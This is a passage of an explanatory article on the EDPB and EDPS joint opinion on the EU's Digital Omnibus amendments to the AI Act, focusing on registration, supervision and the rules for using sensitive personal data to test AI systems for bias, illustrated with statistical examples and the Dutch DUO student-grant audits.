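# The EDPB and EDPS joint opinion on the Digital Omnibus on AI

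## The AI Act, the proposed changes and the two data protection bodies

*EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) is formal advice from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) on a proposal to amend the AI Act. The Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and has been in force since 1 August 2024. The European Commission, the EU's executive, which drafts its legislation, made the proposal on 19 November 2025 to simplify the Act. The two bodies adopted their opinion on 20 January 2026. They supported the aim but wanted tighter limits on the use of sensitive personal data and firmer guarantees of independent data protection supervision. They also wanted to keep a public registration duty that the Commission meant to drop.

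### The two bodies and their advice

The two names are easy to mix up, and the EDPS even supplies the EDPB's secretariat, but the bodies do different work.

The EDPB consists of the EDPS and the heads of the national data protection authorities in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Each country's authority is an independent body that enforces data protection law. The EDPB explains in *The European Data Protection Board* that its task is to ensure that countries consistently apply the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, and the Law Enforcement Directive, its counterpart for police and criminal justice. When national authorities cannot agree on a cross-border case, the board settles it with a binding decision. Anu Talus chairs the board.

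The EDPS is a single office-holder with a staff. The post dates from 2004 and has a five-year term, renewable once, according to EUR-Lex's *European Data Protection Supervisor*. Wojciech Wiewiórowski held it when the joint opinion came out. The EDPS does for EU institutions roughly what a national authority does for companies and public bodies in its own country. The office monitors how EU institutions handle personal data and advises them on new legislation, according to the EDPS's *About* page. Under the AI Act, the EDPS also enforces that Act for the AI systems that EU institutions use.

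The consultation followed Article 42 of Regulation (EU) 2018/1725, the data protection law for EU institutions. The Commission must consult the EDPS after adopting a legislative proposal that affects people's rights over the processing of their personal data. It may also consult the EDPB if the proposal is of particular importance for those rights, and the two bodies then work towards a joint opinion. They have up to eight weeks to deliver it in writing. The Commission sent its request on 25 November 2025, and the opinion followed on 20 January 2026, the last day of that period.

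Article 42 does not oblige anyone to follow a joint opinion. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national ministers sit, decide together on the text of EU laws and can disregard the opinion. It still has some practical weight, because the board's members run the authorities that enforce the GDPR. A company that plans to use sensitive data under a new provision of the AI Act has good reason to find out how those authorities interpret that provision.

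### How the AI Act works

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets stricter rules for AI that poses greater risks. It bans a few practices and allows high-risk systems only if they meet detailed requirements on data governance, documentation, transparency, human oversight and robustness. Some other systems have only transparency duties, such as marking AI-generated content, and the rest have almost no duties. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT series or Google's Gemini, which can perform a wide range of tasks. A model is a component of a system, the working product that someone builds around it, so a single model can be part of thousands of systems.

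Most duties fall on either providers or deployers. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online guide to the Act, defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A deployer is an organisation or person that uses an AI system in a professional capacity. If a software firm sells a tool that ranks job applications, the firm is the provider and the employer that buys the tool is the deployer. An employer that built the tool for its own use would be both.

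An AI system can be high-risk under either of two annexes to the Act. Annex I lists EU product safety laws, which cover products such as medical devices, toys and aircraft. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a safety assessment by a third party. Annex III lists sensitive uses of AI in areas that include biometrics, education, employment, law enforcement, migration and the courts. A tool that ranks job applications falls under Annex III.

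Under Article 6(3), a system with an Annex III use is exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The provider makes that assessment, and no authority has to approve it in advance. Under the Act as it stood in January 2026, the provider of a system exempted in this way (a "self-exempted system") had to document the assessment and register the system in a public EU database.

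Several authorities share the work of enforcement, and much of the joint opinion concerns the borders between them.

| Body | Task |
|---|---|
| Market surveillance authority | National body that enforces the AI Act's rules on AI systems |
| AI Office | Part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models and some AI systems |
| Data protection authority | Independent national body that enforces data protection law, including where an AI system uses personal data |
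| Fundamental rights authority | National public body, such as an equality body, that enforces EU law protecting fundamental rights and can obtain AI Act documentation for that purpose |
| EDPS | Enforces both data protection law and the AI Act within EU institutions |

One body can hold more than one of these roles. A country may appoint its data protection authority as a market surveillance authority, and a data protection authority also counts as a fundamental rights authority. Unlike the others, the AI Office has no separate legal existence. Under Article 3, every reference to it in the Act is a reference to the Commission. This makes it awkward for the Office to supervise the use of personal data, because Article 8(3) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights reserves control of compliance with data protection rules to an independent authority. The AI Act also leaves data protection law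 intact, so a high-risk system that processes personal data must comply with both sets of rules, usually under two different enforcers.

The numbered articles of an EU law create rights, duties and powers. Before them come the recitals, numbered paragraphs in which the legislators give their reasons. Courts use recitals to interpret unclear articles, but a recital cannot create a duty or a power by itself. Some recitals only record a procedural step. *Recital 180* of the AI Act, for example, records that the EDPB and EDPS gave a joint opinion on the original draft on 18 June 2021.

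In the 2025 proposal, the Commission explained in a recital that the AI Office would have no authority over AI systems used by EU institutions. The EDPB and EDPS welcomed this but still insisted on an express exclusion in Article 75 itself, which gives the AI Office its powers.

### Why the Commission proposed amendments

When the European Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the bans and the rules on general-purpose models already applied. The high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2027 for Annex I systems. The Commission argued in the proposal that Europe was not ready for them.

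The first problem was that technical standards were late. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, which European standards organisations write at the Commission's request, its system is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. Without one, each provider has to work out alone what a broad term such as robustness requires of its product. The Commission asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC for the high-risk standards in May 2023. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the service has since updated, they missed a deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025. Only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, so the Commission's concern about standards was justified.

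Many national governments were also late and had yet to designate the authorities that would enforce the Act or the conformity assessment bodies, the outside testers that must check some high-risk systems before sale. The Commission expected both delays to raise compliance costs for businesses and public authorities and to slow innovation.

The proposal was also part of a broader political campaign to cut regulation for the sake of competitiveness, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Niestadt, 2026). The campaign drew on Mario Draghi's report on the European economy. The Commission's call for evidence in autumn 2025 received 513 responses. Most respondents strongly supported simplification but disagreed about what it should involve. Several business representatives wanted a new timetable for the high-risk rules, while non-governmental organisations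 and citizens disputed the need for one. Small firms asked for guidance and support tools more than for changes to the law.

The proposal bears the name Digital Omnibus on AI, an omnibus being one act that amends several laws at once. In it the Commission proposed to:

- tie the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support, with final dates of 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems;
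- let providers and deployers of all AI systems and models use special categories of personal data (sensitive data, on matters such as ethnicity, health or religion) to detect and correct bias;
- end the registration of self-exempted systems in the EU database;
- replace the duty of providers and deployers to ensure AI literacy, meaning staff who understand AI and its risks, with a duty of the Commission and member states to encourage it;
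- give the AI Office sole supervision of systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, and of systems within very large online platforms and search engines;
- route requests from fundamental rights authorities for companies' AI Act documents through market surveillance authorities;
- allow the AI Office to run an EU-level regulatory sandbox, a supervised scheme in which developers test an AI system for a limited time before release;
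- widen the testing of high-risk systems in real-world conditions outside sandboxes;
- extend the lighter regime for small and medium-sized enterprises to small mid-caps, firms that have just outgrown that category;
- drop the plan for a uniform template for monitoring high-risk systems after sale;
- give providers of generative AI already on the market six more months to mark its output as artificial;
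- let conformity assessment bodies seek designation under the AI Act and product safety law with a single application;
- adjust the links between the AI Act and other EU laws, including the one on civil aviation.

The late standards justify the first item on this list but have little to do with most of the others, for which the Commission cited the general aim of reducing administration. The Commission expected the package to save roughly €297 million to €433 million. Niestadt puts the maximum at €429.5 million a year. More than half of that, €222.75 million, would come from the change to AI literacy, which had no connection with the delays that prompted the proposal.

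The Commission did not prepare an impact assessment, the study of options and effects that normally accompanies a major proposal. It described the amendments as technical and saw no policy options it could meaningfully compare. It also expected no change in the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because the amendments would not alter the range of regulated systems or the substantive requirements. As Niestadt observes, not all stakeholders accepted this, and the Commission's own guidelines call for an assessment whenever it has a choice between policy options.

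A permission to process data on people's health or ethnicity in connection with any AI system is poorly described as "technical", though the word fits a single application form for testing bodies. The Commission's choice of procedure suggests the same, since it consulted the EDPB under the paragraph of Article 42 that covers acts of particular importance for data protection.

### The joint opinion

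The EDPB and EDPS adopted the joint opinion on 20 January 2026 and published it the next day. It has 52 numbered paragraphs on fifteen pages. After the background and general remarks, it covers seven subjects: sensitive data for bias testing, registration, EU-level sandboxes, the powers of the AI Office, the powers of fundamental rights authorities, AI literacy and the timetable for the high-risk rules. The part on registration includes a short passage on smaller companies. The opinion does not cover the Commission's parallel plan to amend the GDPR, which the EDPB and EDPS (2026) addressed in a separate opinion in February.

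Paragraph 3 limits the joint opinion to the points of particular importance for people's rights in the processing of personal data, so the two bodies' silence on the monitoring template or the marking of generative AI is not a sign of approval. They still interpreted their remit broadly, commenting on AI literacy and company size, which have only an indirect link with personal data. They connect literacy to personal data by arguing that trained staff are better able to protect fundamental rights and comply with data protection rules.

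The EDPB and EDPS support reducing the administrative burden as long as this does not lower the protection of fundamental rights, in particular the right to data protection. Their position is close to that of the Commission, which had promised to simplify the rules without reducing protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. The two bodies and the Commission disagree about whether particular amendments keep that promise.

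The two bodies make one argument that applies to the whole proposal, which is that the legislators had already lightened the Act while drafting it. They give the exemption in Article 6(3) as their example. If the 2024 text was a compromise between burden and protection, a safeguard in it may have been agreed in exchange for a concession, and removing only the safeguard would undo the balance between the two. This is a reason for care, but it does not prove that the compromise was right, and the legislators reached it before anyone had tried to apply the high-risk rules.

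The two bodies opposed two changes outright, ending registration for self-exempted systems and removing the literacy duty from companies. They accepted the wider use of sensitive data in principle, but under narrower conditions than the Commission had drafted. They welcomed EU-level sandboxes and saw benefits in central supervision by the AI Office, but wanted the role of data protection authorities written into the text. They were worried about the delay of the high-risk rules but somewhat resigned to it. They conceded that some of the Commission's reasons were at least partly objective, and asked that the delay be as short as possible.

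In an EDPB press release of 21 January, the heads of the two bodies both welcomed the proposal and raised concerns. Talus argued that innovation and efficiency can coexist with the accountability of AI providers, and praised the sandboxes and simpler procedures. She added that data protection authorities "must maintain a central role" wherever personal data is involved. Wiewiórowski welcomed simplification "when it clarifies obligations, empowers individuals, and strengthens trust", and warned that the AI Office must not interfere with independent supervision of the EU institutions' own use of AI. Each was also defending their own office's role. Their arguments may still be right, but this is a reason to test the opinion's claims about supervision as closely as those about sensitive data or registration.

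After negotiations in the spring of 2026, the amendments became law as the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July.

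## Why testing an AI system for bias can require sensitive data

To test whether its AI system treats two groups differently, an organisation has to know who belongs to which group. This is fairly easy for age, which is often on file already, but hard for ethnicity, religion or health, because EU law in principle forbids organisations to use such data. The joint opinion's first disagreement with the Commission is about how far to relax this ban for bias testing.

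### Sensitive data and protected characteristics

Article 9(1) of the GDPR bans any processing of special categories of personal data, also called sensitive data. Processing includes collecting or storing the data. The special categories cover racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, health, sex life and sexual orientation.

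Two of the exceptions in Article 9(2) matter for bias testing. A person can give explicit consent, or an EU or national law can permit the processing for reasons of substantial public interest. Such a law must be proportionate to its aim, respect the essence of the right to data protection and include specific safeguards. Article 10(5) of the 2024 AI Act gave this type of permission to providers of high-risk systems that need sensitive data to detect and correct bias. The Commission's proposed Article 4a would have extended it to all providers and deployers.

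EU discrimination law covers a different set of characteristics from Article 9 of the GDPR. The EU's equality directives protect age, disability, gender, religion or belief, racial or ethnic origin, and sexual orientation (van Bekkum, 2024, *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*). All of these except age and gender are also special categories of data under Article 9. A company can therefore check its hiring tool for bias against women or older applicants under the ordinary GDPR rules, but needs an exception to Article 9 to do the same for ethnic minorities or disabled people. The directives do not protect some special categories, such as political opinions and trade union membership.

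Even without the ban, many organisations would lack the data to test for bias. Employers, for example, often do not know their applicants' ethnicity (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025). Allowing organisations to use sensitive data for bias testing therefore often means allowing them to start collecting it.

### How auditors measure bias

The AI Act does not define bias. In this field the word usually means a measurable difference in how a system treats different groups. The simplest measure compares the share of each group that the system flags or rejects. Other measures compare mistakes, such as how often a bank's system rejects applicants in each group who would have repaid the loan. To use those measures, a tester has to know the right answer in each case as well as the person's group.

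A difference between groups is not necessarily illegal discrimination. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage, but a court can still accept the rule if it is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. Without measuring the difference between groups, it is hard to begin arguing about whether the rule is legal.

Developers cannot remove bias from an AI system just by deleting ethnicity from its inputs, because other inputs, called proxies, can stand in for it. In a Spanish pension case of 2012, the EU's Court of Justice treated part-time work as a proxy for sex, since more than 80% of part-time workers in Spain were women. Postcode can similarly be a proxy for ethnicity. Inputs that reveal little alone can also form a proxy together, and an AI system with thousands of inputs has many possible combinations. To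 find out whether an input is a proxy for ethnicity, van Bekkum argues, the developer has to compare it with data on ethnicity, so deleting that data makes the bias harder to find.

In an invented example, a city uses an AI tool to screen 10,000 permit applications and flag some for extra checks. Of the applicants, 9,000 belong to the ethnic majority and 1,000 to a minority. The tool flags 8% of the majority and 14% of the minority. The city does not record ethnicity, so it can see only that the tool flagged 860 people, or 8.6% of all applicants.

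Suppose the city now guesses each applicant's group from their postcode. It correctly identifies 70% of minority applicants but also labels 10% of majority applicants as minority.

| Group | Applicants | Flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual majority | 9,000 | 720 | 8.0% |
| Actual minority | 1,000 | 140 | 14.0% |
| Guessed majority | 8,400 | 690 | 8.2% |
| Guessed minority | 1,600 | 170 | 10.6% |

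The measured gap is now only 2.4 points. The guess is right for 88% of applicants, but because the majority is so much larger, 900 of the 1,600 applicants guessed to be in the minority are really in the majority. Their lower rate pulls down the average for the guessed minority. In general, the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by the difference between the minority's real share of the guessed minority and its real share of the guessed majority. Here that difference is 43.8% minus 3.6%, or about 0.4, and 0.4 times 6 points gives 2.4.

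This calculation assumes that errors in the guess are unrelated to who gets flagged. If the tool relies on postcode, the assumption fails. Suppose it flags 17% of minority and 15% of majority applicants in the postcodes that the city treats as minority areas, and about 7% of both groups elsewhere. The true rates are still 14% and 8%, a gap of 6 points, but the measured gap is now 8.7 points.

Both errors appear in real data. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, used records of 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their race. They matched each voter with the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and gender in the same postcode. Black voters' premiums were on average $2.66 a month higher than white voters'. The researchers then replaced stated race with a guess from name and address, a kind of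 method that US regulators have used to look for discrimination in lending. Mislabelling alone would have cut the gap to $1.71, but the measured gap rose to $3.42 because both the errors in the guess and the premiums varied by neighbourhood.

An auditor who can only guess which group people belong to cannot tell which of the two errors dominates. Finding no bias across the guessed groups does not rule out bias across the real ones. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that a system's output can be independent of people's guessed group and still depend on their real one. Guessing may also fall under Article 9, since a label such as "probably minority" is a statement about someone's ethnicity.

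### Alternatives to collecting sensitive data

The most obvious alternative to a new legal permission is to ask for volunteers, because explicit consent is already an exception to the ban. But consent must be free, and a job applicant may not feel able to refuse a prospective employer. Relying on volunteers also produces small samples. If 100 of the 1,000 minority applicants in the permit example state their ethnicity, the standard error on the minority's rate (the typical size of the chance error) is about 3.5 points. The plausible range is then roughly 7% to 21%, which includes the majority's 8%, so the city could not be confident that there is any gap. With all 1,000 records, the standard error would be 1.1 points. Volunteers may also differ from people who don't volunteer. For example, people who distrust the authorities might be both less likely to answer and more likely to be flagged,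 and having more volunteers would not correct for that.

The GDPR does not apply to anonymised data, because nobody can trace them to a person. A table of how many people the tool flagged in each ethnic group is enough to measure the gap. But someone must first hold identifiable records to make that table. The table is also of little use for testing a corrected version of the tool, because the test needs each applicant's full set of inputs. The more of those inputs the city keeps, the easier it is to work out who the applicants are.

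Synthetic data are artificial records with the same statistical patterns as real ones. Van Bekkum observes that a provider can normally generate representative records only from a real sample that includes the sensitive characteristic, so the provider still needs sensitive data. Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Internal Data*, tried to avoid this by combining two sources. A bank might know its customers' savings, occupations and loan outcomes, while a census shows how race varies by occupation. Their method joins the two sources through occupation and generates artificial customers with all four attributes.

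They tested it on three standard research datasets covering income, reoffending and credit risk. They split each dataset into two tables with one variable in common, trained a classifier on the table without the protected characteristics, and measured its bias on both synthetic and real records. The two measurements were mostly close. In the income data, the best version reproduced the ratio between women's and men's rates of favourable outcomes to within 0.002. The match was weaker for age in the credit data.

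Two of the method's three versions assume that race has no further connection with savings or loan outcomes once occupation is known. If a bank's system treats black and white electricians differently because they tend to have different savings, synthetic customers built this way cannot show it. The experiment also tested the method under favourable conditions, because both tables came from the same dataset and described the same population, whereas a bank's customers can differ a good deal from the people in a census.

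A national statistics office can offer a better option because it may already hold the real characteristics of the people concerned. It can link this data to an organisation's records internally and release only group totals. The Netherlands provides an example.

### The Dutch student-grant audits

Between 2012 and 2023 the Dutch student finance agency, DUO, checked whether students who received the grant for living away from home lived at their stated address. An algorithm gave each student a risk score based on type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. Vocational students, younger students and students who lived near their parents scored higher. Staff then chose whom to investigate from the ranked lists. The algorithm was a handful of fixed rules, perhaps too simple to count as AI under the Act, and did not use ethnicity or nationality. The Dutch data protection authority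 later found that the criteria rested on "experience and common sense" without objective justification, according to DataGuidance, a legal information service.

Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) recounts that reporters suspected DUO of targeting students with a migration background, but early evidence rested on surnames and estimates. The consultancy PwC tried using migration statistics by postcode, but could not establish with certainty whether DUO had treated equal cases equally. Such statistics cover everyone in a postcode, and the students there who receive grants may have a very different mix of backgrounds.

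Statistics Netherlands then provided data on the students themselves. For 1,401 groups of students, defined by characteristics such as education, age, distance and risk category, it reported how many students were born outside Europe or had a parent who was. It rounded the counts to the nearest ten and withheld very small groups, so the auditors never saw an individual student's background. The results appear in *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), by the Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit.

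Of the 248,650 students with the grant in February 2014, 22% had a non-European migration background. Compared with students of Dutch origin, they were:

- 2.0 times as likely to receive a high risk score;
- 6.2 times as likely to be selected for a check;
- 3.0 times as likely to have a home visit that found nothing wrong.

The statistics also made it possible to identify the proxies. In the lowest levels of vocational education, 63.3% of students had a non-European background, against 13.2% at university. Living close to one's parents was also a strong proxy. Age had the opposite effect, because students with a non-European background were older on average and the algorithm gave older students lower scores, but it did not cancel out the other two.

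Checking only the algorithm could have missed much of the problem. In 2019, students with a non-European background were slightly less likely than those of Dutch origin to receive a high score (0.9 times), partly because DUO did not know the addresses of many of their parents and put those students in a separate "unknown" category. Staff still selected students with a non-European background 3.6 times as often as those of Dutch origin. In 2014, even among students with a high score, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be selected. Algorithm Audit found no sign of prejudice among individual officials and suggested that the working instructions might have contributed.

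Although the auditors had many records of which students DUO selected, they had too few unbiased records of misuse to tell whether students with a migration background actually misused the grant more often. DUO had looked for misuse mainly where its own process pointed, and the random sample was too small.

Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues later audited the same algorithm without group labels (*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, 2025). Their tool sorts people into clusters with similar characteristics and keeps splitting the cluster in which treatment varies most. It then tests on separate data whether the differences between clusters could be due to chance. Among 214,599 students from 2014, it found three clusters, in which the algorithm had rated 50%, 19% and 3% of students as high risk. The researchers used the national statistics to estimate that 41%, 17% and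 10% of students in these clusters had a non-European background.

The match is striking, but the clusters alone are less informative than it suggests. The algorithm scored students on education, age and distance, and the tool clustered them on the same three characteristics, so large differences in risk scores were to be expected. Without the national statistics, an auditor would have learned mainly that DUO gave high scores to vocational students living near their parents, as it had designed the algorithm to do. Holstege and colleagues therefore present the tool as a starting point for human experts and say that it cannot establish discrimination by itself.

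The DUO case shows that an audit can succeed without the audited organisation receiving sensitive data, which is a reason not to assume that every provider must collect its own. But the approach depended on a public register and an office able to link it to DUO's records. Few private companies can rely on either, and a register of birthplaces has no data on religion, disability or sexual orientation.

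### The risks of collecting the data

If the city in the permit example asked all its applicants for their ethnicity, it would have a list of 10,000 people's names, addresses and ethnicities. Hackers could steal this list, and people cannot change their ethnicity as they would a stolen password. Van Bekkum notes that the risk of a breach grows the longer a provider keeps the data.

The city might also use the list for other purposes. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) gives the example of a company that collects sensitive data to correct bias in recruitment and later uses them for marketing. This would break both the AI Act and the GDPR, but would be hard for an outsider to notice. A public authority could do more serious harm by using the list to discriminate when deciding whom to investigate.

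*The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, adds two objections. Storing sensitive data can threaten privacy or lead to stigmatisation even if nobody misuses the data. And methods for building non-discriminatory AI are still immature, so people might give up their privacy without getting a fairer system. The second objection is weaker when the data are used for measuring bias than for correcting it. The DUO figures were useful before anyone had repaired the algorithm, because they showed that students had been treated unequally and where it had happened.

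Organisations can reduce these risks by testing on a sample, deleting the data soon afterwards or leaving the data with a trusted third party. Using a smaller sample makes the test less precise. In the permit example, cutting the minority records from 1,000 to 100 roughly triples the standard error. Data protection law favours the smallest sample that is adequate for the test, but for a small minority group that may still include nearly all its members.

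A Dutch state commission on discrimination advised the government to stop using data-driven profiling in public services, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*. Ending profiling would leave no profiling algorithm to test. At DUO, however, much of the inequality arose when staff made their selection, and measuring that inequality also required data on students' backgrounds.

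In paragraphs 9 and 10 of the joint opinion, the EDPB and EDPS accept that using sensitive data to find and correct bias can create additional risks for the people whose data are used, but they argue that if bias goes undetected, the system may pose a wider risk to everyone whose data it later processes, and even to society as a whole. They add that no list of high-risk systems can be complete, so a system outside the list can also harm people.

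This reasoning is sound, but the two bodies give no example or estimate of either risk. The people who bear the privacy risk are often not those who benefit. In the permit example, this year's applicants would hand over their data largely to benefit future applicants. The case for testing is therefore strong when a system makes important decisions about many people over a long period, and weak when it has few users or little effect on their lives.

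Legal scholars questioned the limits of Article 10(5) well before the Commission proposed to change it. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) noted that the draft exception left out providers of systems that were not high-risk. In an example from Van Bekkum, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights told the dating app Breeze that it was allowed, and required, to adjust its algorithm to prevent discrimination. Dating apps are not on the high-risk list, so Article 10(5) did not allow Breeze to use sensitive data for this. The example supports the claim in paragraph 10 that the list will always have gaps.

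Van Bekkum also criticises the restriction to providers and to the datasets used in development. Whether a difference between groups amounts to discrimination depends heavily on context, and the deployer usually knows the context better than the provider. A firm that sells the same permit tool to twenty cities may find no bias in its training data, while the tool flags minority applicants in one city at nearly twice the majority's rate. Letting the cities run their own tests would help expose this, but twenty more organisations could then hold lists of people's ethnicity.

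## The limits on using sensitive data for bias testing

The Commission proposed to let every provider and deployer use sensitive data for bias testing, and to relax the standard for using it. The EDPB and EDPS accepted the wider permission, with limits, but not the lower standard. The legislators followed them on most points but left out one limit, which would have allowed this use for systems outside the high-risk category only where the effects of bias were "sufficiently serious".

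### The wording from 2024 to 2026

Under Article 10(5) of the 2024 Act, a provider of a high-risk system could "exceptionally" use sensitive data to the extent "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. This permission accompanied the same providers' duty under Article 10(2)(f) and (g) to check their data for, and act against, biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination.

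The European Commission proposed to replace Article 10(5) with a new Article 4a. Its first paragraph required only that the processing of sensitive data by providers of high-risk systems be "necessary". The second allowed deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models, to process such data "where necessary and proportionate". In recital 6, the Commission justified the wider permission by pointing out that discrimination can also result from systems that are not high-risk, but it did not explain there why the standard should be lowered.

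In March 2026 the Council and Parliament each settled on its own draft. EPRS (2026), Parliament's research service, reports that the Council restored strict necessity. Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington, reports that the responsible committees in Parliament did the same, and that both they and the Council kept "necessary and proportionate" for the wider group. It adds that both limited that group to addressing biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination.

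| Text | Providers of high-risk systems | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 Act, Article 10(5) | Strictly necessary | No permission |
| Proposal, November 2025 | Necessary | Necessary and proportionate |
| Council draft, March 2026 | Strictly necessary | Necessary and proportionate, for listed biases |
| Parliament committees' draft, March 2026 | Strictly necessary | Necessary and proportionate, for listed biases |
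| Adopted law, July 2026 | Strictly necessary | Strictly necessary, for listed biases |

On this comparison, the adopted text is stricter for ordinary systems than either draft, which is unusual because negotiators normally settle between the two positions. But Parliament may have wanted this result all along. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, an official summary of the position the full Parliament adopted on 26 March, uses the word "necessary" for the wider group, but adds that members introduced safeguards so that such processing happens only when strictly necessary. If so, the negotiators gave Parliament's aim a firmer wording. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* lists strict necessity for both high-risk and other systems among the terms of the political deal.

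The word "proportionate" disappeared from the second paragraph along the way. Nothing much depends on this, because the GDPR's public-interest exception requires proportionality anyway.

No provider could ever rely on Article 10(5), because the legislators deleted it with effect from 27 July 2026, before it was due to apply with most of the high-risk rules on 2 August. When the two bodies wrote in January that strict necessity "currently applies", they meant a rule that had been enacted but did not yet apply. Neither side in the dispute therefore knew from experience whether the stricter standard prevents abuse or deters useful tests.

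### What the word "strictly" changes

"Necessary" and "strictly necessary" differ less than the dispute over them suggests. The EU's Court of Justice has held for years that exceptions to data protection apply only so far as strictly necessary, so it might have interpreted "necessary" in much the same way. Police forces would have faced the stricter standard regardless, because Article 10 of the Law Enforcement Directive imposes it on all their processing of sensitive data. In every version of the text, organisations could use sensitive data only if they could not achieve the same purpose with other data.

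The stricter standard matters most for how much data an organisation may collect once it has shown that it needs some. In the earlier example, a city's permit tool flagged 14% of minority and 8% of majority applicants for extra checks, a gap of 6 points. If the city asked all 10,000 applicants for their ethnicity and everyone answered, it could estimate this gap to within about 2.2 points, compared with about 3.1 points if it asked a random half. Either survey would show that the gap is real, so the city would struggle to justify asking the other 5,000 people under strict necessity. It could more easily argue under plain necessity that the extra precision justified asking them.

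But the city does not know the size of the gap in advance. If the tool flagged only 10.5% of minority applicants, the gap would be 2.5 points, with a margin of error of about 2.0 points for the full survey and 2.8 for the half. Only the full survey could distinguish this gap from chance. A sensible city would start with half the applicants and ask the rest only if the result was unclear. It would use a slightly stricter statistical threshold, because testing the data twice raises the risk of a false positive. Strict necessity is workable with this approach, though it makes the test slower and requires someone who understands statistics.

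### The two bodies' argument

In paragraphs 7 to 16 of the joint opinion, the EDPB and EDPS argue roughly as follows:

1. EU law bans the processing of sensitive data in principle, so exceptions should be narrow.
2. Bias can also do harm outside the high-risk list, which can never be complete, so a wider permission is acceptable in principle.
3. To prevent abuse, the permission should cover ordinary systems only where the risk of adverse effects from bias is serious enough to justify using sensitive data.
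4. Strict necessity should apply to everyone, and only for the kinds of bias that the 2024 Act already covered.
5. A recital should give examples of ordinary systems that justify such processing.
6. The article should make clear whether it creates a duty to test or only a permission.
7. Data protection authorities should be the main supervisors.

The call for narrow exceptions rests on settled case law, but a narrow reading here favours data protection over non-discrimination, which is also a fundamental right under Article 21 of the EU Charter. An exception that protects minorities from biased decisions differs from one that saves a company money. The two bodies still have the stronger case, because a company could easily misuse this exception. Any organisation can say it is testing for bias, and outsiders have little means of checking.

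The two bodies were right to accept a wider permission. The Commission could instead fill gaps in the high-risk list by adding new uses to Annex III. Providers of those systems would then have all the high-risk duties as well as the permission, whereas Article 4a gives ordinary providers the permission without those duties. But amending the list takes time, and the full set of duties would be excessive for something like a dating app. It would also have done nothing for deployers, whom Article 10(5) left out even when their system was high-risk.

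The EDPB and EDPS's requirement that the effects of bias be sufficiently serious is harder to defend as written. They offer no scale or list of factors, so a company would have to guess where the threshold lies. If it guessed wrong, it could face a GDPR fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Skipping the test would usually bring no penalty under the AI Act, so a cautious legal department would advise against testing in any doubtful case, and some harmful biases would go unnoticed.

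An organisation cannot always tell how serious a bias is before testing for it, but it normally knows what is at stake in the decision. A city knows that refusing a permit can stop someone from opening a restaurant, whether or not its tool is biased. The test is supposed to find out how likely and how large the bias is. A threshold based only on the stakes would therefore be usable. But the EDPB and EDPS referred to the "risk of adverse effects", and risk usually combines probability and severity. They could have avoided the problem by asking for a threshold based on the type of decision.

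The joint opinion says little in defence of applying strict necessity to everyone, except that the 2024 Act already set this standard for high-risk systems. It does not explain why a rule for providers with a legal duty to test should also suit deployers who test voluntarily. A deployer may be a small organisation with no statistician, yet it has to prove that no other data would work. Still, an organisation should probably not hold a list of people's religions if it cannot explain why it needs one.

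The request for examples was reasonable, since neither the proposal nor the Commission's accompanying staff document contained any. The legislators added only one, in recital 9, about tools that score applications for public permits or licences. Readers may assume from a single example that the rule covers only similar cases. The legislators gave no example for AI models, where guidance would have been more useful because the provider of a general-purpose model often cannot know who will use it or for what decisions, and so has trouble identifying which biases matter.

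The two bodies were right that the word "may" caused a problem, but they described it too broadly. Article 10(5) also used "may", and nobody doubted that it was a permission, but the Commission's phrase "Paragraph 1 may apply" left it unclear whether the paragraph applied. The ambiguity mattered because, to process sensitive data under the GDPR, an organisation needs both an exception to the ban in Article 9 and a legal basis under Article 6, which all processing of personal data requires. If the legislators had extended the duty to test to everyone, organisations could have used compliance with a legal obligation as their Article 6 basis, but those without a duty have to find a different one.

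### The six conditions

The European Parliament and Council kept the six conditions that the Commission had carried over from the 2024 Act. They apply in addition to the GDPR and cover every organisation that uses Article 4a:

- **(a) No adequate substitute.** The organisation cannot detect and correct the bias effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data.
- **(b) Technical protection.** It limits re-use of the data by technical means and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures. These include pseudonymisation, which means replacing names with codes and keeping the key separately.
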